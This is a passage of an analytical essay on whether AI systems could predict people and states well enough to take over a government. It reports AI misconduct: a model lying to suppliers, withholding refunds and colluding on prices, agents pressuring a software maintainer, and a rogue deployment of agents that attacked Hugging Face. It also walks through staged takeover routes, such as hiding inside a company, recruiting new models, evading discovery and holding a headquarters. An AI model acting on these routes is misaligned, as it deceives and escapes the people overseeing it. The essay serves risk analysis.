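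An AI's obvious flexible plan is to gather resources. Carlsmith roughly defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, so an AI that accumulates money and computing power doesn't need to know which crisis it will use them in. It does need to avoid alarming people while it does this, because banks and regulators watch for unexplained wealth, and other people want the same resources. This plan also leaves the hardest predictions for later, because to seize power the AI eventually needs soldiers to stop obeying the government.

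An AI could also wait for an opportunity it had not foreseen. In January 1917 Lenin, then in exile in Zurich, told young socialists that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The Russian monarchy fell within two months. The new government ordered his arrest in July after armed demonstrations failed, and he fled to Finland. In the autumn he judged that the government had few defenders left, and his party took power in November, although his senior colleagues Kamenev and Zinoviev had opposed an uprising as too dangerous.

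Lenin's forecast in January was badly wrong, but his assessment in the autumn was right. To use an opening, an agent needs an accurate model of the present and the next few weeks, which is much easier to get than a model of the next decade. Such success stories are misleading, however, because historians write less about the many revolutionaries who waited for an opening that never came.

Waiting is riskier for AI systems than it was for Lenin, because their developers may replace them before an opening appears. If a suitable opening has a 5 per cent chance of appearing each year, an agent that waits 20 years has a 64 per cent chance of seeing one, but a model that is replaced after two years has only about a 10 per cent chance. The model could wait longer if its successors shared its goals or if copies of it escaped the developer's control. It would also have to recognise a real opening,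 because developers can stage false ones to test models, and an agent that fell for one would reveal its intentions. Claude models have mistaken real companies for part of an exercise. An AI planning a takeover would have to avoid that mistake and also avoid mistaking an exercise for reality.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead a research institute that has long warned about AI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can predict who will win a contest without being able to predict how. A chess player facing the program Stockfish can be almost certain of losing but cannot foresee its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does.

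The standard chess rating formula gives a player's expected score from the rating difference alone, without any information about the moves. A player rated D points above an opponent expects to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. With an 800-point advantage, roughly the gap between the best programs and the best humans, the expected score is 0.99.

The chess analogy is a good answer to people who refuse to worry until someone describes exactly how an AI would take over, because a weak description of the AI's plan is little evidence about the plan a stronger planner would find. But the analogy cannot show that takeover resembles chess, which Barak and Edelman dispute. Chess players see the whole board, every move has a certain effect, and thousands of recorded games show how large a stronger player's advantage is. Where luck or chaos matters more,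 even a much better player wins less reliably. For example, backgammon experts regularly lose single games to amateurs. There are no ratings of skill at seizing states, and the human record consists mostly of contests between people of similar ability.

Whether an AI could seize power also depends on what it controls at the start. A strong chess program that begins without its queen can lose to a good human player. At present, people control the power stations, the weapons and the computers that AI runs on, so an AI would start with very little. It would start with much more if people had already handed much of the economy and armed forces over to AI systems.

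Carlsmith's later essay describes the extreme case, in which an AI has such a large advantage that it could easily take over by many different methods. Such an AI would hardly need to forecast which method would work. If it had ten independent methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, and could try another whenever one failed, its overall chance of success would be 97 per cent. Carlsmith thinks that an AI might plausibly reach this position, especially if AI capabilities advanced very quickly, but that people may well be able to prevent it.

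## How well do current AI systems model people, institutions and states?

An AI that wanted to seize power over a state would have to predict people well, and Barak and Edelman doubt that any AI would predict people much better than humans using AI tools. Nobody can test that claim directly, but a similar, narrower claim has been testable since 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, rather than to a rival species. It supports this view with a prediction about two tasks that depend on understanding people.

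Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think chance plays such a large part in these tasks that trained people already do almost as well as possible.

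This wording makes the prediction hard to refute. It is consistent with an AI that only matched trained people, and with one that changed people's opinions on matters where they had nothing at stake. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, gives another reason to expect the prediction to hold. People who notice that someone is thwarting their goals work out what is happening and change their behaviour, so a persuader has to keep adjusting. The commenter derives this from theorems about the limits of computation, which have no obvious bearing on politics, but the point is plausible without them.

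### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 with AISI's support. They included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

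All the human persuaders except the random online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and chose the proposals they expected to argue best. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
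| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and five practice conversations | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | An instruction to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

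The coaching tool let the debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, the highest estimate for any individual debater or online worker was 9.9 points. Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person.

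The evidence suggests that the AI persuaded people by making more factual claims, more quickly, rather than by understanding them better than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted very well how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

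To persuade in this way, an AI needs many facts and the ability to write quickly, but very little knowledge of the person it is talking to. The same instruction worked for all ten proposals and in almost every group of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. This is a local world model of one kind of conversation, and it was good enough for the AI to match champion debaters even at human speed. But someone who has two minutes with a minister, or who has to persuade her by telephone, can't use 37 claims. The experiments did not test speech, or persuaders whom the listener already knew and trusted.

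### Acting against one's own interest

The first three experiments do not test the second half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because agreeing with a policy proposal in a survey requires no sacrifice. The fourth comes closer to testing it. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

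The experiment shows that AI can be better than professionals at persuading people to make small charitable donations, but the prediction about self-interest remains largely untested. The sums were tiny, and although giving money away is against one's interest in a narrow sense, most people who give to a children's charity would say afterwards that they had done what they wanted. By contrast, an official who leaks a secret or an officer who ignores an order risks losing their career or going to prison.

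Fraud may be the more relevant comparison. People who send their savings to a swindler believe something false, so the swindler doesn't need to overcome their self-interest. This is why the finding that participants rarely noticed inaccurate claims is worrying. An AI that could convince an official that a fake order was genuine would not have to persuade him to commit treason.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give. This might not matter to a campaign that needs votes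 within days. A plan that depends on someone's loyalty for a year would need many more conversations, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain the effect.

### Forecasting against the best people

Forecasts are easier to judge than persuasion because we eventually learn whether the predicted event happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

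ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Its questions are about events that have not yet happened, so models can't have seen the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. In late 2025, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best language model by 0.017 Brier points and projected that language models would match them in November 2026.

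Several AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions tend to concern one-off events, so they depend more on judgement than questions generated from databases do.

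Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this result. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and teams do better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the statistical adjustment for the old forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

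Good Judgment also suspects some systems of copying the market price. On market questions, the AI is given the current price, which already combines many people's opinions. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, were almost perfectly correlated with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores in a forum post, *The Copier Line*, and found that 442 of the forecasters with enough settled questions had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. The superforecasters had not beaten it either. An AI that copied the price exactly would therefore do very well on these questions without any model of politics.

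AI forecasters probably do more than copy the market. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that the company FutureSearch has its AI bet on questions where the market seems wrong, and that the company's $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6 per cent since June. That gain could be luck, but an AI that only copied the market would have found nothing to bet on.

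### A team of professionals and a team of bots

A separate contest comes closest to the terms of the prediction because the humans are trained forecasters who are scored as a team. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly gives the same questions to a group of its best forecasters and to AI systems that their developers enter as bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best bots has scored against the professionals, where a score of zero would mean that both did equally well.

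| Season | Bots' score against the professionals (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance, but four of the ten professionals did better than every individual bot. As of December 2026, AI had roughly caught up with a team of trained people but had not outperformed it, so this half of the prediction had held. The trend gives little reason to expect it to hold much longer, unless both teams are now close to the limit of what anyone can know. In that case the bots would stop improving at about the professionals' level, as Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning implies.

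On 5 September 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, beating human competitors, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, Hindustan Times reports. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it. The entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and the questions ranged from the price of oil to a hantavirus outbreak, so the result only partly measures skill at forecasting geopolitics. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

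As with persuasion, much of the bots' advantage comes from handling more information in less time. The same forecaster says his company's system read election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents for a question about Ethiopia, and monitored Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. It can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He also finds that the systems are sometimes too confident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

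The clause about "simple automated tools" makes the prediction harder to test as AI improves. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. If the tools include the best AI forecaster, people can repeat its answers and never fall behind. The prediction then can't fail, so we can't use it to test whether people understand politics as well as the AI does.

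### Predicting events and predicting the effects of actions

An AI can forecast a coup accurately without being able to work out how to cause one. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests mostly measure passive prediction, whereas changing events requires predicting the effects of actions.

Suppose that one government in ten faces a military plot. Most of these governments suspect the plot, and 80 per cent dismiss the head of the army, but half suffer a coup attempt whether they dismiss him or not. Of the other governments, 10 per cent dismiss the army chief for ordinary reasons, and 1 per cent suffer an attempt. A forecaster who knew only about dismissals would correctly expect an attempt in 24 per cent of the countries that dismissed the army chief and in 2 per cent of the others. An AI that took this to mean that dismissals cause coups might try to start one by forging evidence to get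 an army chief dismissed, but in this example the dismissal would not make a coup more likely.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), written after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that little is known about how well AI systems answer conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. When the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The staff thought that AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters. Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead, because it doesn't show whether the first event causes the second or is only a warning sign of it.

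The institute is trying to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on from there many times to see what difference it makes. Nobody can do this with a real country, so there may never be a direct test of how well an AI predicts the effects of its actions on a government.

The forecast horizons are also short. The Metaculus Cup lasts about four months, and a system can join ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts. Hindustan Times cites 2015 research in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, so skill can extend the range of useful forecasts considerably. No one knows whether AI has the same advantage over several years, because good AI forecasters haven't existed that long.

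Both people and AI have forecast AI progress badly. Top forecasters have underestimated its speed year after year, according to Astral Codex Ten. They usually start from how often similar events have happened before and adjust slightly, which works well while the future resembles the past. This method might therefore fail in a political crisis for the same reason, although one run of correlated errors is weak evidence of a general weakness.

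### An AI shopkeeper

To run a business, a system must predict how customers and suppliers will behave over many weeks and act on its predictions. In 2025 the company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine. The AI starts with $500, orders goods by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, more than twice as much as the one person who tried the task.

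Some runs went much worse than average. Every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. In these failures, the models were wrong about their own situation. The individual decisions were easy, so the errors came from the length of the tasks.

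Newer models did much better. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year with about $8,000 on average. It also promised refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about its dealings with their competitors. In a version with several competing machines, it arranged with its rivals to keep prices high. It apparently modelled other traders well enough to see when lying would be profitable. But its suppliers and customers were also simulated, and simulated customers are unlikely to warn other people about a dishonest shop.

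Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the idea with real customers. In the spring of 2025, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and it lost money. When an employee offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and customers repeatedly talked it into discounts. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made no sense when almost all the customers worked for Anthropic. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop, but within days it was offering discounts again.

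The AI shopkeeper had timely feedback throughout, because it saw the price and cost of every sale. It struggled partly because it didn't retain what it learned and partly because it took customers' requests at face value. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree. With a better model of people, it would have noticed that customers often ask for discounts just to see whether they can get one.

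A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and added another AI as chief executive to supervise Claudius. The shop's finances improved, and Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures that required Claudius to check costs and delivery times before answering a customer. In the same month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a similar machine in its own newsroom, which its journalists deliberately tried to defeat. They persuaded it to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, and used forged board documents to strip the AI chief executive of its authority. The machine ended more than $1,000 in debt.

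All these shopkeepers used models from 2025, and later ones are much better at long tasks, so the same tricks may work less often now. The difference between the two settings still matters, because an AI that tried to gain power over an institution would meet people more like the journalists than like ordinary customers. The journalists wanted the system to fail, learned from each attempt and told each other what worked, while ordinary customers mostly want to buy something.

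### The software maintainer who refused

In August 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent had put pressure on a real person, the maintainer of a piece of software, who refused. A maintainer decides which changes to accept into a program that others rely on, so one who gave in could expose many users at once. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had no responsibility for the policies they discussed and nothing to lose by agreeing.

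One refusal is little evidence about what AI can do. Maintainers have given in to pressure from people. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. In 2022, other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. He made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden way to break into computers that used the program. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

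The attackers persuaded their human target but failed because of a stranger they had no reason to think about. They spent more than two years on the attack and did most of the persuading through good work. An agent that presses a maintainer for a day uses a much weaker method. AI systems can write useful code and run many accounts, so they have the means to copy the slower method, but they would have to keep a consistent identity and purpose for far longer than any of the tests above lasted.

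### Months, coalitions and opponents who adapt

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how long one conversation's effect on opinion lasted, but they did not test whether it would survive months of opposing arguments. In an election, both parties can use AI, and if each moves voters by similar amounts in opposite directions, much of the effect may cancel out. An AI trying to get a particular candidate elected would have to predict what the other side would say next.

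Coalitions are even harder to predict from tests on individuals. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot alone, another will join if one person is already rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, only the first person riots. A survey could hardly distinguish the two crowds, because their averages are almost identical. Officers deciding whether to obey a government also watch what the others do. An AI that could shift every officer's opinion by 13 points could still not predict whether the officers would mutiny or one would act alone and be arrested.

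In the simulated nuclear crises, the opponent responded to each move, but it was another language model, and each game had only two sides. Research on the board game Diplomacy does involve coalitions of people, because its seven players negotiate privately and usually need allies to win. In 2022, Meta announced Cicero, an AI that played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once. Cicero had to predict when people would keep their promises, and it did this well. But in Diplomacy the board shows every army, the rules stay the same throughout the game, and every player knows that the others may lie.

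## Could a takeover be built from local steps?

Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, had to deal with six rivals from the first turn of every game. An AI seeking power over a state might be able to start inside a single company, where a local model may be enough, and put off dealing with ministers and generals for years. It could also rely on sheer numbers, or on a human ally who already understood the country's politics. If any of these approaches would work, a takeover need not start from an accurate global model.

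### From one company to a state

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, described the company route in an online post in August 2026 and in more detail on the Dwarkesh Podcast. It starts with a rogue deployment, a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents using a small share of an AI company's computers. The company trains new models every few weeks, and the group tries to recruit them, so it becomes more capable without doing the research itself. Meanwhile the company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the group controls how the company develops its next systems. By then governments and armed forces may depend on those systems, and the group could seize what Cotra calls hard power.

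| Stage | What the agents have to predict | Who moves it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining a foothold | The company's computers, and what its security staff will notice | The agents |
| Keeping the foothold | What investigators will look for, month after month | The agents |
| Recruiting new models | How the company trains and checks models, and how a new model will respond | The agents |
| The company hands over its work | Very little | Managers who want faster progress |
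| Governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's systems | Very little | Officials and officers who fear falling behind |
| Seizing hard power | How officials, soldiers and other states will react | The agents |

Only the last stage requires a model of the state. The two stages before it are a form of gradual loss of control, in which the agents only have to keep their position while other people change the world around them. They don't have to forecast politics ten years ahead, so Barak and Edelman's argument about long-term planning does little to rule out most of this route.

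The early stages do require a model of the company's staff. The agents of July 2026 did badly at this. According to Cotra, they barely thought about humans and seldom considered what people would do even one or two steps ahead. On 19 July, agents that had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters acted so conspicuously that OpenAI's security staff noticed and soon shut them down.

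Cotra takes little comfort from this, because the same models also work as chatbots that advise people about their families. They have a good model of people, but the agents didn't use it. Cotra thinks that if the ExploitGym paper had described human reviewers instead of an automated check, the agents would probably have planned around them. This is hard to test because OpenAI has withdrawn the main model involved.

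The agents also don't need to want power at the start. In Cotra's account, a rogue deployment might begin as extra help for agents with impossible tasks. In July, such agents had limited computing budgets and could not start new agents. She finds it plausible that such a group would gradually become devoted to keeping itself going and recruiting better models. This is the most speculative step in the route. An agent that only wants to pass a test has no obvious use for an army, and the July incident lasted only days, too short a time to show how a group's aims would change over years.

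### What "more than 50% of the way" meant

When Cotra said the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover, she was comparing it with the reward hacks that researchers had documented six months earlier, not estimating a probability. A reward hack gets a high score without doing the task, and the typical example was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. She judged that the step from that to more than a thousand agents running joint research projects was larger than the remaining step to a takeover.

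Her scale has four components: how many agents take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-term their unwanted goals are, and how deceptive they are. All four concern what agents are inclined to do, and none measures how well they could predict a government. The July agents' behaviour could therefore be more than halfway to a takeover while their knowledge of the world is much less than halfway there.

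In the same passage, Cotra wrote that she expected extremely rapid advances over the next six months. Some readers took this to mean she was predicting a takeover within that time. One listed possible methods, such as an army of robots, a pathogen or nuclear weapons, and objected that most would not be available so soon.

Cotra added an explanation on 30 August. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the longer version, in which the path to takeover leads "through first taking over the AI company itself". The six months apply only to the first stage. She expects that agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment by then. She gives no date for the later stages, and said in the interview that she was very unsure when AI would outperform human experts in every field.

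Other people drew different lessons from the incident. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, pointed out that administrator access to OpenAI's cluster was already a step towards a foothold. He doubted that agents had left a rogue deployment behind, but thought the public evidence did not rule it out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most worried by the agents' cooperation, because AI systems might coordinate better and much faster than people. Some critics saw little more than a badly secured test. Poor security does explain much of what happened in July, and Cotra agrees that how hard it is to gain a foothold depends on the company's security.

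OpenAI says in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that it has since isolated such models more strictly, encrypted their stored copies and begun monitoring everything they do, including their reasoning. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. These measures directly address the first two stages, but the evidence for them comes from OpenAI itself.

### Could a foothold last?

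For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined internal models and confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to find and remove it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In August, Cotra gave a more recent but much less systematic personal judgement that agents might already be able to set up a lasting deployment, and probably would be able to within six months unless security improved dramatically.

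Whether a foothold can last matters more than whether it can start, because the later stages depend on changes in society that could take years. If people had a 5 per cent chance of discovering the group each month, it would have a 54 per cent chance of lasting one year but only a 5 per cent chance of lasting five. If recruiting better models halved the monthly chance of discovery every year, the group would have a 31 per cent chance of lasting five years.

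Cotra accepts that slower AI progress would give people more chances to notice the group, but she doubts that doubling the time would ensure that they did. This is in effect the second assumption, that the group becomes harder to find as it improves. People would also have better tools for finding it, including AI models from other companies, and any model the group recruited might report it. In July no agent did so, although a few considered it.

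Even after a group of agents is discovered and fails, later agents can learn from it if its records survive. OpenAI found that the agents of 19 July, which ran on a different model, had come across the earlier agents' message board and built on their work. But the company learns too, so each new group is likely to face better defences than the one before.

### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. He sets aside why they would want to, and asks what would happen if, "for some weird reason", people kept building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity.

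His figures come from an earlier report by Cotra. He considers the first system that can do whatever a person could do by working remotely from a computer, and assumes that it arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power used in training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

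Karnofsky compares AIs to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People would take such an enemy seriously even if no member was a genius.

The argument shows that an AI may not need a better model of the world than people have, but not that a local model is enough. A system that can do any remote job, including a diplomat's or a political adviser's, already has a broad model of roughly human accuracy. Current systems have reached about that level in forecasting contests but have done much worse when people deliberately tried to fool them, as the journalists did with the vending machine.

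Having many copies of an AI helps most at steps that allow many tries. A million copies can start a thousand businesses at once and keep the ones that succeed. At a step that allows only one try, extra copies can help only by giving better advice. Suppose 101 advisers must each judge whether the army will obey the government, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model and all make the same mistake, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. Real copies would do somewhere between the two, because they could do separate research but would tend to interpret what they found in the same way.

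Karnofsky's assumption that the systems cooperate is even more important. If 1 per cent of the 300 million copies joined a revolt and the rest kept working for people, the rebels would face 297 million copies of equal ability. Karnofsky discusses the objection that no single group could win because many companies and governments would have AI. He replies that this balance would not help if the AI systems shared goals that differed from ours, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI against that of humanity. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that cooperation can spread quickly among agents facing the same problem. But all of them belonged to one company, so the attack is weak evidence that competing companies' systems would unite.

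People could also switch off the computers. Karnofsky concedes that this would make a revolt harder, and he argues in an appendix to the Cold Takes essay that the AI systems would need at least one "headquarters", with servers and property that people could not shut down. He suggests that human allies might provide it, or that AI systems already operating military equipment could defend territory. Governments might hesitate to attack a headquarters that had weapons and allies, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

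At this point the plan depends on politics again. Predicting whether a government would tolerate a hostile base on its territory, or whether a neighbour would shelter one, requires an accurate global model, and the AI systems could lose their headquarters if they get it wrong. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a revolt, but notes that in civil wars people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

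### A human who already knows the politics

An AI could do without its own model of politics if a person supplied the political understanding. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company might use AI to seize power in a country, even an established democracy.

Coups are hard because the plotters need other people to cooperate. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A widely used list by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne includes 457 attempts in the same period, so about half failed. Many plotters were senior officers who knew their armies well, but they still had to predict whether soldiers would obey. Forethought observes that coups often succeed because people expect them to.

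Someone with robots that obeyed only them would not need to predict whether soldiers would follow orders. In 1991, officers refused the coup plotters' order to storm the Russian parliament, but robots trained to obey the plotters would have carried it out. Forethought adds that plotters would not need to automate a whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

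The robots in such a coup would need only local models. They would have to know how to surround a building and hold a road, while the plotter would decide which building mattered and whom to arrest. But Forethought is mostly concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts, including at political strategy and persuasion. In one of its scenarios, a president with sole access to such a system uses it to win elections by a landslide and gradually weaken every check on his power. That scenario requires an AI with an excellent global model, and it may be harder to achieve than a coup with obedient robots.

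Forethought describes how an army could come to obey one person without anybody having planned a coup. During a crisis with a rival power, a government hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify clearly which comes first. Years later, the head of state gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out.

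A coup led by a person could become an AI takeover. Forethought warns that the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI, leaving no other person with any power over the state. If the AI had only appeared to be loyal, it might then seize power. It would have needed a model of the ruler and his tests of its loyalty, while he would have had to predict how the courts, the public and the rest of the army would react.

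A system without a global model could most plausibly end up ruling a state if a human plotter seized power with an army of autonomous robots, because the plotter would take the steps that require a global model. No state has such an army, and Forethought stresses that the AI would have to be far more capable than the systems of 2025. The plotter would also have to know that the robots would obey an illegal order, and could hardly test this without revealing the plan. A ruler who depended entirely on AI would have strong reason to examine it closely, though he might no longer have anyone able to do so.

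### The steps that allow only one try

In the 20-step example, the AI had a 90 per cent chance of judging each step correctly. It had one try at five of the steps and up to three tries at each of the other fifteen, so the plan succeeded 58 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the AI is much worse at predicting governments than computers, and has only a 50 per cent chance at each one-shot step. The table compares the two cases for plans with fewer one-shot steps.

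| One-shot steps out of 20 | Plan succeeds if the AI is right 90% of the time at those steps | Plan succeeds if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 58% | 3% |
| Two | 80% | 25% |
| One | 88% | 49% |

An AI with a poor model of politics gains far more from removing one-shot steps than an AI with a good one. In an invented example, cutting these steps from five to one makes the poorly informed AI about 16 times as likely to succeed, and the well-informed AI only about one and a half times as likely. By removing such steps, a route through a company or a human ally could be dangerous even if AI remained bad at predicting what states will do.

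In Cotra's route, the AI has to avoid discovery throughout and then make one open move against the state. By then the group would have newer AI models, and people might already rely on its systems for defence. It could therefore build its model of the state late, and that model could be less accurate than the one an AI starting with nothing would need. Cotra says little about this stage except that governments and militaries might by then depend fully on the systems. Other countries would still have their own armies and perhaps nuclear weapons, and the group would have to predict their reactions without having seen anything similar.

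The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario get only one chance at an earlier step, when people first realise that a headquarters exists and decide whether to attack it. Having many headquarters could reduce the danger, since losing one would not end the revolt. But an attack on one would alert people to look for the others.

In a human-led coup, the plotter takes the most dangerous step, and the AI takes its own step only after the coup has succeeded. The AI still depends on the plotter's judgement being accurate, because if the coup fails, the people who defeated it are likely to dismantle the robots. About half of past coups have succeeded, though obedient robots would presumably improve the odds.

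All of these routes become harder if governments avoid depending on one set of AI systems. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers and that no single person be able to command enough of it to stage a coup. A plotter who controlled one developer's robots would then have to predict what the other developers' robots would do, and a rogue group inside one AI company would have to predict the behavior of weapons that ran on a competitor's models.
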